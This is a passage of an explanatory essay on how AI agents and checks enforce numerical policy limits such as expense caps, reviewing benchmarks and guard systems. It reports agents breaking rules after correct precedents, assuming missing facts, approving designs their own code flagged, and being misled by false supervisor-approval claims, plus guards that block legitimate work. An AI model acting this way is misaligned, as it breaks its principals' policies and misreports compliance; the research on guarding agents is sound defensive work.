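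Still, the same habit would be easy to miss with a spending cap. An expense agent could accept a note that reads "dinner, 74 dollars" without opening the receipt, and its decision would be correct whenever the note was accurate. Employees who learned this could write "74 dollars" in the note for a 78-dollar dinner. A tester can expose the problem by including claims in which the note and receipt disagree.

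Sometimes the number the agent needs is missing. In another case from *RGDT-Bench*, a model had to decide whether a transaction between two basketball teams was legal, but the facts included only one team's total salary. The model wrote that "we can assume" the other team was below the league's salary cap, and approved the deal. This time the assumption led to the wrong answer. In an expense system, the safe response to a missing amount is to ask for it.

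### When one approval leads to another

A correct decision early in a session can make a wrong one more likely later. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, studied small models that run on a user's device and decide whether to carry out requests from a larger model elsewhere. In one kind of task, refunds above the agent's limit needed a manager's approval. After correctly paying one refund that had this approval, agents became more likely to pay a later one that didn't.

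For the Tokyo claim, this would mean that an agent correctly approves a 90-dollar day that a manager signed, then wrongly approves the 78-dollar day that no manager has seen. Both amounts are over 75 dollars, so both need a manager's signature.

All 13 models in the study avoided violations less often after a correct approval of this kind than after an ordinary one, though the effect was tiny in some of them. Nemotron-3.5, the most affected, avoided a violation in 94.5% of runs after an ordinary item and 47.1% after the misleading approval. Qwen3.8-27B fell only from 100% to 98.9%. These figures combine refunds with file deletion and software package removal, which have no numerical limit. In a separate test, agents approved timesheets, which needed an HR exception if they exceeded a weekly limit on hours. Four of seven models showed a clear effect, and four did again on new timesheets.

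The main experiment was unusually hard in one way, because the instructions never stated the rule. The models had to infer from each record whether the item was restricted, without extended reasoning. But Tian and colleagues also ran four models on tau2-bench's telecom tasks with reasoning on and an explicit rule against restoring a suspended phone line after its contract had ended. All four broke the rule more often just after restoring a line they were allowed to restore.

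The agents seem to copy their earlier decision instead of checking the new case. Writing each item's status next to it removed at least 87% of the effect in every model tested. Violations also became more common when the earlier item's value, such as a refund amount, was closer to the restricted item's, even though this similarity has nothing to do with whether a manager approved it. Further training on suitable examples almost eliminated the violations.

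The study covered only models small enough to run on a single graphics processor, so larger models may not behave this way. For small models, a test that presents each claim in a new session would miss the problem. An auditor who looked for the first mistake in the session would also have trouble explaining the violation, because every decision before it was correct.

### Baggage fees, taxes and salary caps

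Most office tasks require little arithmetic, but *RuleArena* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024) tests models on 95 real rules that combine numerical limits with longer calculations. In 300 of the 816 problems, the model calculates the cost of a flight and its checked bags under American Airlines' fees. In another 300, it calculates a person's or family's income tax under US rules. In the remaining 216, it determines whether transactions by teams in the NBA, the US professional basketball league, comply with the league's salary rules. The model receives the rules and the case in one prompt, so these problems are simpler than agent tasks in that respect. Code calculated the correct answers for baggage and tax, and people who knew the NBA's rules wrote the basketball problems.

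Models from 2024 did badly. Without a worked example, GPT-4o solved 2% of the easiest baggage problems and none of the hardest. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model with extended reasoning, solved 54% of the easiest and 21% of the hardest. On the easiest problems, o1-preview applied 97% of the rules it used correctly, but it used only 89% of the rules it needed, and a single missing fee makes the total wrong. Models most often left out rules that apply only in certain cases, such as the charges for bags that exceed a numerical limit on weight or size.

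Zhou and colleagues give one example of each main type of error, and in all three the model compared the value with the limit correctly:

- **Baggage.** A bag measured 64 inches and weighed 98 pounds. The model found it over the 62-inch and 70-pound limits and identified the fees as 30 and 200 dollars. The airline charges only the higher of the two, but the model added them.
- **Basketball.** A team had 140 million dollars in salaries, and the figures in the example imply a cap of about 140.6 million. The model correctly placed the team below the cap, by less than half a percent, but then applied the exception for teams above it. That let the team offer a player about 12.8 million dollars instead of 8.0 million.
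- **Tax.** The model saw that an income of $146,144 was above $100,000 and chose the right worksheet. It then multiplied the income by 0.24 and got an answer 20 dollars too high.

These three examples show that a low score on problems like these may come from what happens after the comparison, but they are too few to establish how often models misjudge a limit.

Newer scores on the same benchmark are hard to reconcile. *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, 2026) reports that OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, given the rules in a prompt, solved 38% of the baggage, 7% of the tax and 25% of the basketball problems. Three other open models solved at most 2% of the baggage and tax problems. But the visible replies averaged only 63 tokens for baggage and 28 for tax, which leaves little room to write out a calculation. Rewording the questions without changing their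 meaning lowered GPT-OSS-120B's scores to 27% for baggage and zero for tax.

Two papers with the same lead author tested models on the same 80 harder baggage problems. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) found that o3 scored highest among models answering directly, at 37.8%, and reached 90.8% when it wrote a program after seeing examples. With direct answers, GPT-5.1 scored 28.4% and GPT-5.2 scored 29.9%. Two months later, *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) reported direct-answer scores of 86.3% for GPT-5.1 and 2.5% for GPT-5.2.

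GPT-5.1 got its higher score with extended reasoning switched off, so extra reasoning can't explain the improvement. The prompt or the way the software read the answers could plausibly account for much of the difference. Until someone explains it, neither score is good evidence of how well these models apply baggage rules. In the later paper, letting GPT-5.2 search the rules with tools raised its score from 2.5% to 36.3%, but the open models scored close to zero with the same tools.

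None of these three papers tested the leading models of late 2026. *RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested some of them on 240 different problems, in which an agent has to search files for both the rules and the facts. A language model graded the answers. GPT-6.1-Sol had the highest overall score, 55.3%. It scored 85.9% on tax but only 26.9% on procurement.

Yuan and colleagues also gave the agents a verified list of the relevant rules, so they only had to find the facts and apply the rules. GPT-6.1-Sol's tax score barely changed, at 86.4%, while its procurement score rose to 43.1%. Finding the rules was therefore only part of its difficulty with procurement.

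## Running totals and later changes in lending, insurance and spending

Tests on real loan applications, legal invoices and reimbursement claims suggest that language models can catch many policy violations, including some that people overlook, but none of these tests measures accuracy near a numerical limit. They also check one application or invoice at a time. Many limits apply to a total that grows over a day, a trip or several years, so an enforcer can compare every amount correctly and still let the total exceed its limit.

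### A bank's lending policy

*LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes a prototype that checks companies' loan applications against the lending policy of Erste Bank, an Austrian bank. The policy has 90 numbered paragraphs over 50 pages. Some limits appear only in an annex that lists different thresholds for each country, so the model has to look up the right value before it can make a comparison.

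Claude Opus 4.8 first extracted the rules about the content of an application. Voboril ran this step five times, and each run produced 34 to 36 rules, including all 16 that an expert considered critical. The model then checked 11 real applications against 36 rules, one rule at a time, for a total of 396 checks.

The applications contained 13 known policy exceptions (departures from the policy that the bank may permit but must document). The model marked 11 of them. In one miss, it identified the exception but marked the rule as satisfied because the application already mentioned the exception. In the other, it did not flag that a loan lacked covenants (promises by the borrower, such as to keep a certain financial ratio). The application listed covenants from an earlier loan, and the model could not determine which loan they belonged to.

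The model also found problems that people had overlooked, such as missing collateral. But it wrongly flagged some rules, and Voboril reviewed only selected findings with an expert, so the number of false alarms is unknown. In 106 of the 396 checks, the model returned something other than "compliant". A person would have to read nearly ten findings per application, although some concern the same problem and others arose because the model lacked a document.

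One of the reviewed findings depended on a numerical threshold. Small and medium-sized companies above a certain turnover need a full questionnaire on environmental, social and governance risks, while those below it need only a shorter form. The model correctly identified that the company's turnover was below the threshold and flagged the shorter form as missing. This example comes from a real document, but it is a single case, and Voboril doesn't say how close the turnover was to the threshold.

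The sample is also small. The checker found 11 of 13 exceptions, or 85%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 98%. Every application had at least one known exception, so the test can't measure how often the checker would raise false alarms on an application with none.

### Caps in lawyers' bills

In *Better Bill GPT*, Whitehouse and colleagues compared six models with human reviewers on 50 legal invoices, some real and some synthetic, containing 492 line items. Nine experienced reviewers supplied the correct answers. The billing guidelines capped hotels at 300 dollars a night, meals at 75 dollars a day, rental cars at 50 dollars a day, and each person's billable time at eight hours a day.

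The table shows some of the results. The line-item score is an F-score, which combines the share of flags that were right with the share of violations the reviewer found.

| Reviewer | Decision to approve or dispute the invoice | Finding the improper line items |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 63% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84% | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84% | 52% |
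| Experienced lawyers | 72% | 43% |
| Experienced non-lawyers | 68% | 37% |

The scores for whole invoices are higher because one improper item is enough to justify a dispute, even if the reviewer misses the others.

Whitehouse and colleagues don't score the caps separately. The nine experts largely agreed on which items to dispute but much less on the reasons, with an agreement score of 0.33, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. People should rarely disagree about whether $320 exceeds $300, so many disputes probably involved vaguer rules, such as the ban on charging for clerical work.

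The human reviewers also recorded what they would do in practice, given factors such as the relationship with the law firm. They would have departed from their strict reading of the guidelines in about 20% of decisions. These departures raised their agreement with the experts from 72% to 78%, so the experts may have been somewhat lenient too. If so, a model that applied every cap literally could score lower as a result.

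A score of 92% on 50 invoices is consistent with a true accuracy of about 81% to 98%. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. The researchers work for Onit, which sells software for managing legal bills, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

An enforcer may have to work out which rule covers an expense before it can apply a cap. The guidelines list meals both as overhead that the client won't pay for and as a travel expense that it will reimburse up to 75 dollars a day. A 40-dollar lunch is therefore acceptable on a business trip but not at the office.

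A lawyer can exceed the eight-hour limit without any single invoice showing it. If a lawyer bills the same client for five hours on each of two cases in one day, the client pays for ten hours, but each invoice shows only five because the guidelines require a separate invoice for each case. The reviewers judged each invoice independently, so the study couldn't test whether a model would detect the ten-hour total.

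### Claims and expenses in daily use

*Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger system. Portugal's government reimburses people who make their homes more energy-efficient, and it received about 80,000 applications with an average of 11 documents each. GPT-4o extracted details from the documents, and the system compared them with what the applicant had entered. If the invoice totals differed, for example, the system flagged the application for a person to check. It also applied some limits, such as requiring a property record to be no more than six months old at the time of application.

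The researchers tested about 7,000 of these checks, from 200 applications. The output was accurate in 88% of them, and reviewers could skip manual validation in about 76%. The system rarely missed a real error. After it was introduced partway through the programme, reviewers' productivity rose by 20.1%, and the share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8% to 20.4%. But there was no control group, so some of the improvement could have come from reviewers gaining experience.

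Most of the sample checks test whether two documents agree, so the 88% doesn't measure accuracy in applying limits. Some reviewers lost confidence in the system after seeing errors, even though these were usually minor or false alerts. A company could have the same problem with an AI expense reviewer that wrongly blocks many expenses.

Published figures on software that audits employee expenses mostly describe how much work it saves. Business Travel News' *AI Auditing Fraud Detection Tops Satisfaction Levels* quotes a manager at the lighting company Signify, who says 10% to 15% of expense reports still need a manual audit. The chemical company IFF estimates that its system saves the work of at least three full-time employees. Neither company gives an error rate, and the work saved doesn't measure accuracy, because a tool that approved every expense would save even more.

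IFF also had to correct a rule because the system was rejecting every minibar purchase, including bottles of water. The company changed the rule to reject only purchases above a certain cost, which gave the system another numerical limit to apply.

Limits on totals are common in expense policies. Ramp analysed 10,000 policies and found that 66% set a daily cap on meals, with a median cap of $75. Its *Edit your policy when using Policy Agent* tells customers to state limits per person, per day and per trip. The agent can enforce a trip limit only if the expense history it receives covers the whole trip. Ramp's agents review more than a million expenses a month and approve three-quarters of those within policy without a person seeing them.

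Human reviewers also miss excessive spending. A Pentagon watchdog's review of government credit cards found $500,000 of worrisome spending that had gone unnoticed in one year, including withdrawals from casino cash machines (Stars and Stripes, 2025). Supervisors missed much of it because a third of them weren't using the data systems available to them.

### Correct checks that still allow a violation

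Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, examine processes in which every step passes its own check but the whole process breaks the policy. Their analysis is conceptual, with invented examples and no experiments, so it can't show how often this happens. Three of the four authors have email addresses at RunCtrl, a company that could profit from the kind of monitoring they propose.

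In one example, an insurer must refer a customer to a manager before quoting a price if the customer's losses over the past five years exceed 250,000 dollars. The first document shows losses of 210,000, so the customer correctly passes the check. Another document then adds a claim of 75,000, which brings the total to 285,000. The system applies the limit only in the earlier step, before it reads this claim, so it issues a quote without a referral.

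Card payments can change in the same way. A reviewer might approve a 70-dollar restaurant charge when the card is authorised, before a 12-dollar tip raises the final amount to 82 dollars.

Kurady and colleagues accept that running the check last solves the problem for one quantity, but argue that it fails when several quantities become final at different times, such as an insurer's loss total and its premium. This is only partly convincing, because the insurer could check them all together just before it commits to the contract. That check would need access to the whole record, which Kurady and colleagues themselves recommend. They also maintain that no component is defective, but an engineer could reasonably call it a design fault to check a total before all the documents have arrived.

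Suppose a purchasing agent may spend up to $100 per purchase without approval and up to $250 a day. It makes three purchases of $90. Each is below $100, but the running total goes from $90 to $180 to $270, so the third purchase breaks the daily limit. If the company checks only individual purchases, the agent could make ten $90 purchases in a day and spend $900.

An enforcer that sees only one purchase lacks the information it needs, so better arithmetic would not help. The same problem arises with the two Tokyo receipts.

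A third example concerns a count instead of a sum of money. An insurer's policy sends any application with three or more material exceptions to a more senior person. The system finds four possible exceptions, and later steps remove three of them:

| Step | Exceptions left | Escalation required by the count |
|---|---|---|
| Initial review | 4 | Yes |
| Treat two addresses as the same property | 3 | Yes |
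| Remove a past loss as a duplicate | 2 | No |
| Judge a difference in floor area to be immaterial | 1 | No |

Each of these changes alone would leave three exceptions, so the application would still go to the senior person. Together they prevent that escalation, even though no step has the authority to decide who reviews the application. It makes little sense to blame the step that takes the count below three, because in a different order another step would have done so.

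This example is weaker than the other two. Kurady and colleagues distinguish between correcting an error, which has one right answer, and making a judgment call. If the two addresses are the same property and the loss is a duplicate, there were never more than two genuine exceptions, and the policy didn't require escalation. The policy is broken only if some of the removals were open to dispute. Expense reviews could raise the same difficulty if a company sends any report with three problems to a director and the software can dismiss problems as minor.

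A summary can also repeat a number accurately but leave out the words that explain it. In the paper's last example, an insurer's file records a loss of 180,000 dollars as "under investigation", and a later summary keeps the amount but omits that phrase. If the investigation raised the loss by more than 70,000 dollars, that loss alone would exceed a 250,000-dollar limit, and a manager who had read only the summary would have had no reason to expect it.

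### Recomputing totals and reserving money

For the insurance example, Kurady and colleagues recommend recomputing the total from the original records before the customer's contract takes effect. The insurer would add 210,000 and 75,000, compare the total of 285,000 with the limit, and refer the customer to a manager. The purchasing agent needs a new check on its daily total. The system has to keep the original four exceptions and record why each later step removed one.

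Recomputing a total gives the right answer only if the system reads and matches the records correctly. The system might count one loss twice because it appears under two claim numbers, or misjudge whether a claim dated near the start of the five-year period falls within it. Errors in reading individual amounts also compound, as they do across the steps of a single claim.

A recount that requires judgment is even less reliable. If one language model wrongly dismisses an exception as immaterial, a second model may well make the same mistake. Kurady and colleagues therefore want the second judgment to be independent of the first and based on the policy's wording. A company could also show the senior reviewer every exception the software removed, but that would use some of the time the software was meant to save.

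Payments that happen at the same time create another difficulty. Suppose a company has a daily limit of 250 dollars and its agents have already spent 180. Two agents each ask to spend 60. If the system checks both requests before recording either, each appears to fit within the remaining 70 dollars. The company then spends

180 + 60 + 60 = 300 dollars.

*AESP* (Wang, 2026) proposes a way to prevent this in a protocol for agents that make cryptocurrency payments. The software checks the budget and reserves the money in a single step, so no other request can come between the check and the reservation. After the first agent reserves 60 dollars, only 10 remain, and the second request goes to a person. Once the software signs the payment, the reserved money counts as spent. If signing fails, the software releases the money.

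In Wang's design, an agent can't exceed its limit by giving work to other agents, because their spending also counts against its budget. But the limits for different currencies are separate, so an agent with one budget in dollars and another in euros has no combined cap. Wang aims to block at least 90% of unauthorised payments while stopping or escalating no more than 5% of legitimate ones. The software exists, but Wang has not yet tested whether it meets these targets.

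Reserved amounts can cause false blocks. If a hotel places a hold of 200 dollars on a card and the bill comes to 150, the extra 50 dollars is unavailable until the hotel releases it. In the meantime, the system may refuse another purchase by an employee who is within the limit.

The company also has to decide what period a total covers. With a $250 limit for each calendar day, an agent can spend $250 just before midnight and another $250 just after. Wang's daily limit covers any 24-hour period, which would stop the second payment. The same method would be wrong for an ordinary meal cap, because an employee who spends $40 on dinner at 8 p.m. on Monday and $40 at 7 p.m. on Tuesday would be counted as spending $80 in one day.

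Ripple's *Policy best practices*, which advises companies on controlling digital payments, recommends combining a limit on each transaction, a limit on spending over a rolling period, and a maximum for total spending. The first prevents a single large loss, the second prevents small payments from adding up quickly, and the third limits the total if payments continue slowly for months.

### How US law adds up cash transactions

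US banks have had to keep running totals for decades, because the 10,000-dollar limit for reporting cash covers a whole business day. Under eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, a bank must add together the transactions it knows are by or on behalf of the same person. This includes transactions at all its domestic branches, so cash deposits of 6,000 dollars at one branch and 5,000 at another on the same day count as 11,000.

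Under the rule, deposits made at night, on a weekend or on a holiday count towards the next business day. If a customer deposits 6,000 dollars on Saturday and 5,000 on Monday, the bank adds them together. It doesn't add them if the customer makes the deposits during business hours on Tuesday and Wednesday.

Some cash rules add up payments by purchase instead of by day. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) covered cash instalments towards a single transaction or several related ones, so a business that looked only at each day's cash could miss a payment it had to report. A company's limit for a whole trip works the same way, because an employee who books the flight early may have expenses weeks apart that count towards the same limit.

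The bank's task is easier in one respect because the law requires it to report the transactions, not refuse them, so it can calculate the total after the customer has left. A spending cap is useful mainly if it stops a payment before it goes through, so Wang's system needs reservations.

The law also limits the bank's duty to transactions the bank knows belong together. A company's spending cap usually has no such condition, but its enforcer still has to work out whose spending to add up. If one employee pays 110 dollars for dinner for two, the total is over the 75-dollar cap for one person but within the combined allowance of 150 dollars. If two employees split one person's expensive dinner between their claims, each claim may look acceptable. Kurady and colleagues warn that complete records won't help if the system assigns transactions to the wrong person.

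People sometimes split transactions deliberately to stay below a limit, which US law calls structuring. A notice published by FINRA, which regulates US brokers, describes rule changes from 1987 that included civil penalties for structuring. Business Travel News describes a similar pattern in expense claims, in which an employee repeatedly claims cash dinners for exactly one dollar less than the amount that requires a receipt. Adding up these claims would reveal no violation if the receipt rule applies to each expense separately. The pattern is suspicious enough for a person to investigate, but an enforcer that blocked the claims automatically would block expenses that the written policy allows.

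## Combining language models with coded checks

An organisation can use a language model to read the receipts and the employee's explanation and return facts, such as an amount and a date. Ordinary code then converts the amounts, adds them up and compares the total with the limit.

This division leaves fewer steps where an error can occur. In the earlier calculation, six steps that are each 99% accurate all succeed about 94% of the time. Code makes three of them (adding, converting and comparing) practically error-free, which raises the chance that all six succeed to about 97%. If someone has also found the right rule in advance and written it into the code, only extracting the amounts and deciding what counts remain uncertain, and the chance rises to 98%.

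The final decision also has to come from the code. In the engineering tests described earlier, Claude Opus 5 often ran code that printed a limit below the stated load but approved the design anyway. An expense system can prevent this if the payment software accepts a verdict only from the coded check.

### Compiling the 75-dollar rule

A *compiled policy* is a written policy that a person or a model has translated into coded checks before the system runs. The rule to translate here is the travel policy's limit on meals, "up to 75 US dollars a day", and the company's exchange rate is 150 yen to the dollar.

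The developer first lists the fields that the model must fill in for each receipt: the employee's number, the date, the amount, the currency and the type of expense. Each field accepts only one kind of value. The amount must be a whole number, for example, so the software rejects "about 6,000".

Amounts should be stored as whole numbers of the currency's smallest unit, such as cents for dollars or whole yen for Japanese currency. Most programming languages store decimals in a binary form that can't represent 0.1 exactly, so 0.1 + 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004. A program that compared this sum with a limit of 0.3 would find the limit exceeded. In cents, the sum is exactly 30, which doesn't exceed a limit of 30.

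Converting currencies can bring the fractions back. A total of 11,251 yen is 7,500.67 cents, which is over the cap, but a program that drops the fraction gets 7,500 and reimburses the claim. The developer can avoid this by multiplying instead of dividing:

11,251 × 100 = 1,125,100, which is more than 7,500 × 150 = 1,125,000.

The code also needs an instruction for missing values. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, explain why the form of the rule matters here. If a rule blocks an action when a condition holds, a missing fact lets the action through. If it allows the action only when a condition holds, a missing fact blocks it. The second form is safer for a spending cap, and the company can send incomplete claims to a person:

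```
if any required field is missing:
    send to a person
else if total_in_yen * 100 <= 7500 * 150:
    reimburse
else:
    send to a manager
```

The symbol `<=` means "at most", which matches "up to 75 dollars". If the policy said "under 75 dollars", the developer would have to write `<` instead. Tests at 7,499, 7,500 and 7,501 cents catch this mistake and several others:

| Rule in the code | 7,499 cents | 7,500 cents | 7,501 cents |
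|---|---|---|---|
| At most 7,500 (correct) | Reimburse | Reimburse | Manager |
| Less than 7,500 | Reimburse | Manager | Manager |
| At most 7,600 (typing error) | Reimburse | Reimburse | Reimburse |
| At most 75 (dollars confused with cents) | Manager | Manager | Manager |
| At least 7,500 (reversed) | Manager | Reimburse | Reimburse |

Each wrong version fails at least one test. The tests can't show whether the model read the receipt correctly or identified the 600 yen of beer included in the dinner.

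### Fixed limits around a model's proposals

In a simpler arrangement, the model decides what to do and code limits how much it can do at once. *Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy* (Chauhan and Pendyala, 2026) tested language models on managing a load balancer, which is software that shares web requests among servers. About a third of the servers returned an error on 5% of requests. Every 10 seconds, the model read the error figures and could change a server's share of the traffic or take the server out of use.

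Code limited each step to three actions, one server taken out of use, and a change of 50 points in any server's traffic weight. It dropped surplus actions and reduced larger weight changes to 50 points. Across 224 runs with 15 open-weight models, the code intervened on 1.63% of steps. The rate was 5.2% for Qwen3.5 0.8B and 4.0% for the much larger Qwen3 30B-A3B, but zero for Qwen3.5 35B-A3B and Gemma 4 E4B. It was also zero for Granite 4.0 350M, which never took a server out of use. The rate was 0.56% with three servers and 2.38% with nine.

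The system prompt didn't include the limits, so these rates measure how often a model proposes something beyond a limit it doesn't know, not how often it disobeys one it has read. A company can use code to enforce a limit even if the model doesn't understand it.

Chauhan and Pendyala credit the limits with preventing catastrophic overreactions, but they did no runs without the limits. In the worst run, Qwen3.5 2B caused nearly eight times as many failed requests as doing nothing would have, even with every limit in force. A controller that removes one server every 10 seconds can soon remove all the healthy ones. Similarly, if a company caps each purchase but not the daily total, many small purchases can add up to too much spending.

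### Translating a policy into guard code

Several research groups have used models to translate companies' many rules into code. ToolGuard, which Zwerdling and colleagues introduced in 2025, produces a separate guard for each of an agent's tools, such as the tool that cancels a booking. According to Yu and colleagues, a model writes the guards, and the system regenerates them until they pass tests based on examples of compliant and forbidden calls, which a model also writes.

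*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) adds a mathematical proof. A model writes the guard's code and a list of conditions the code must satisfy. For the meal cap, one condition could be that the guard never returns "reimburse" when the total is above 7,500 cents. The system resolves ambiguities in the request, with the user's help if possible, and tests the code. A program verifier then tries to prove that the code meets the conditions. When the guard is in use, another model call extracts the facts the guard needs from the agent's text.

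In tests with agents built on four different models, attacks that try to make an agent misuse its tools succeeded 50% to 64% of the time on average without a defence and never with VeriGuard. An LLM judge with the same information also stopped every attack, but the users' own tasks succeeded less often with the judge (40% to 68% of the time) than with VeriGuard (57% to 85%).

Part of that difference could come from how the system responds to a violation. With one of the agents, task success was 38% when VeriGuard blocked the action and 63% when it stopped only the offending tool call, told the agent which rule it had broken and asked for a new plan. In a separate test of rules about what web users may do, VeriGuard caught at least 99% of the forbidden actions, but 5% to 9% of its refusals were mistaken. None of these tests isolates numerical limits or measures how much of a company's policy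 the code covers.

Other systems use a *solver*, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions, or proves that there are none. Yu and colleagues describe one by Winston and colleagues (2026) that translates a policy into formulas, with help from a model and people, and runs a solver on every tool call. For a single cap, this adds little to an ordinary comparison. A solver is more useful before the system runs, because a developer can use it to check whether two versions of a rule ever give different results. Given "at most 7,500" and "less than 7,500", it would return 7,500, even if nobody had thought to test that amount. This would help most with policies that have many interacting exceptions.

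Yu and colleagues compare that system's design with their own but don't compare results. They cite a result in which FORGE, which uses rules written in the logic language Datalog, raised successful trials from 52 to 88 out of 90, though on only six selected tasks.

In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) translated an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records into Cedar, Amazon Web Services' open-source language for access rules. One model wrote the Cedar rules, ordinary software checked them for errors and contradictions, and a second model checked whether their meaning was right. The Cedar version covers more of the policy than the 23 rules that earlier researchers had coded by hand.

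Mondl and colleagues applied the Cedar rules to recorded agent runs. The rules would have blocked 30% to 58% of the runs on ordinary tasks, depending on the agent's set-up, and 72% to 86% of the runs with prompts designed to cause violations. Among ordinary runs where the agent tried to change a record, they would have blocked 94% to 100%.

A program that blocked every change would score 100% on that last measure. Mondl and colleagues treat each block as a violation and don't measure how many were mistaken. Two of the rules that were triggered most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before any change. Many of the blocked runs may therefore have been safe apart from a missing confirmation. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers may switch off protections that are too strict. The researchers work for Sondera, which developed the enforcement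 software.

### The case for keeping a model as the verifier

Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) argue in *POLICYGUARD* that guard code misses much of what a policy requires. They examined the airline policy in tau2-bench, the customer-service benchmark described earlier, and found that 29 of its 43 requirements depend on the conversation or on an earlier tool result. For example, the agent may book a flight only after the customer has confirmed the details. A guard that receives only the booking request has to give the same answer whether or not the customer confirmed, so it must be wrong in one of the two cases.

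Their system, PolicyGuard, keeps a language model as the verifier. Before each change to a booking, the verifier reads the conversation, the policy and a checklist, then allows the change or sends the agent feedback on what is missing. Kang and colleagues compared it with ToolGuard on 50 airline tasks, including 24 where the agent should refuse the request and 26 where it should carry out a change. The table shows how many tasks each agent handled correctly in all four attempts.

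| Agent | Check | Correct refusals (of 24) | Correct changes (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | None | 18 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | ToolGuard | 21 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | PolicyGuard | 24 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 23 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ToolGuard | 24 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | PolicyGuard | 24 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 18 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ToolGuard | 19 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PolicyGuard | 24 | 6 |

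With ToolGuard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 no longer reliably made eight of the 13 changes that it made reliably without it. With PolicyGuard, none of the agents had a net loss of reliable changes, and they skipped required checks less often. Because there were so few tasks, several of the differences for single agents could be due to chance, but the overall improvement holds when the three agents' results are combined.

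These ToolGuard results come from researchers who were promoting a rival system. ToolGuard's fixed error messages may also explain some of its losses. Kang and colleagues report that agents retried blindly after receiving them, whereas PolicyGuard's messages included instructions for what to do next. A coded check could give more helpful messages too.

Another of their experiments supports the main argument more directly. They used a version of PolicyGuard without the checklist and hid the conversation from the verifier. None of the 104 attempts at the 26 legitimate changes then succeeded, compared with 26% when the verifier could read the conversation.

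The argument is weaker for a spending cap, because whether the day's total is above 7,500 cents doesn't depend on what anyone said. But the conditions around the cap, such as whether a manager approved the claim or a client came to dinner, can depend on a conversation.

### Compiled checks that keep a record

Code can take the conversation into account if the system records the relevant facts. NOMOS, which Yu and colleagues built, compiles a policy into checks that use facts from tool results and the user's own messages. The checks don't use the agent's claims, so an agent can't pass one by stating that the customer agreed. Two identical booking requests can get different verdicts if the customer confirmed only one of them.

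NOMOS has a model read each sentence of the policy and pick, from a fixed list, a condition for blocking an action. People write the list and the code that evaluates each condition. The model repeats the task five times, and NOMOS keeps a rule only if it appears in most of the attempts.

Three of the ten rules that NOMOS compiled from the airline policy contain numerical limits. One allows at most five passengers per booking, another allows payment with at most one travel certificate, one credit card and three gift cards, and the third is the 24-hour limit on cancellations described earlier. People write the code for each condition, so the model never has to translate these numbers into code, and the results don't show how reliably a model would do so. If the airline raised the passenger limit to six, someone would probably have to change the code by hand.

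Yu and colleagues tested NOMOS on tau2-bench with an agent based on Gemma 4, an open model with 26 billion parameters. They used separate hand-written rules to count violations among the agent's changes.

| | Airline, no check | Airline, NOMOS | Retail, no check | NOMOS, retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that broke a rule | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Tasks completed correctly | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

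Much of the improvement depends on how the researchers read one rule, which they took to require a fresh confirmation for each change. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, the violation rates without NOMOS fall to 36.8% for the airline and 13.6% for retail. NOMOS still reduces them to 2.6% and 5.3%.

The study also includes a rare test of an LLM judge near a numerical limit. Yu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, review 160 of the agent's changes. In four cases it decided that a booking made 23 hours earlier was too old for the 24-hour cancellation rule. It also passed six changes with miscalculated baggage charges that the hand-written code had caught. These are only ten errors by an older model, but code that has the right facts can make both kinds of check exactly.

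They then built their own version of PolicyGuard to measure the overhead of a model verifier. It made 347 model calls in 250 airline conversations, and the average conversation took 37.1 seconds, 74% longer than the 21.3 seconds with NOMOS. A NOMOS decision takes a few millionths of a second. The agent completed about the same number of tasks with both systems.

An extra 16 seconds hardly matters for an expense claim that would otherwise wait a day for a manager, but it matters more when a customer is waiting or a system handles millions of actions. The choice of verifier model may be a bigger concern. When Yu and colleagues ran the verifier on a local model, the agent completed 16% of tasks correctly in all five attempts, compared with 32% with NOMOS. Kang and colleagues saw a smaller drop, from 58% to 52% over four attempts, when they replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.4-mini as the verifier.

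People can also mislead a model verifier. When Kang and colleagues had users falsely claim that a supervisor had approved their requests, the number of tasks that the agent reliably refused fell from 24 to 21, which was still more than the 18 with no verifier. For the 78-dollar claim, a coded check could look for the manager's approval in the company's records and ignore any mention of it in the employee's explanation.

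In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) used Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Their 45 rules for tau2-bench cover 43 tools and can refer to earlier events. A model drafted the rules and people corrected them. The researchers then proved that the software makes exactly the decisions the rules require.

The tests of LEANGUARD used five Qwen models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Without LEANGUARD, the agents made at least 33 changes that the rules forbid, in 28 of 1,390 conversations. With it they made none, because by design the software runs only the calls that the rules allow. Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when LEANGUARD refused calls without explanation. When it named the broken rule and gave a hint, success was 70.9%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

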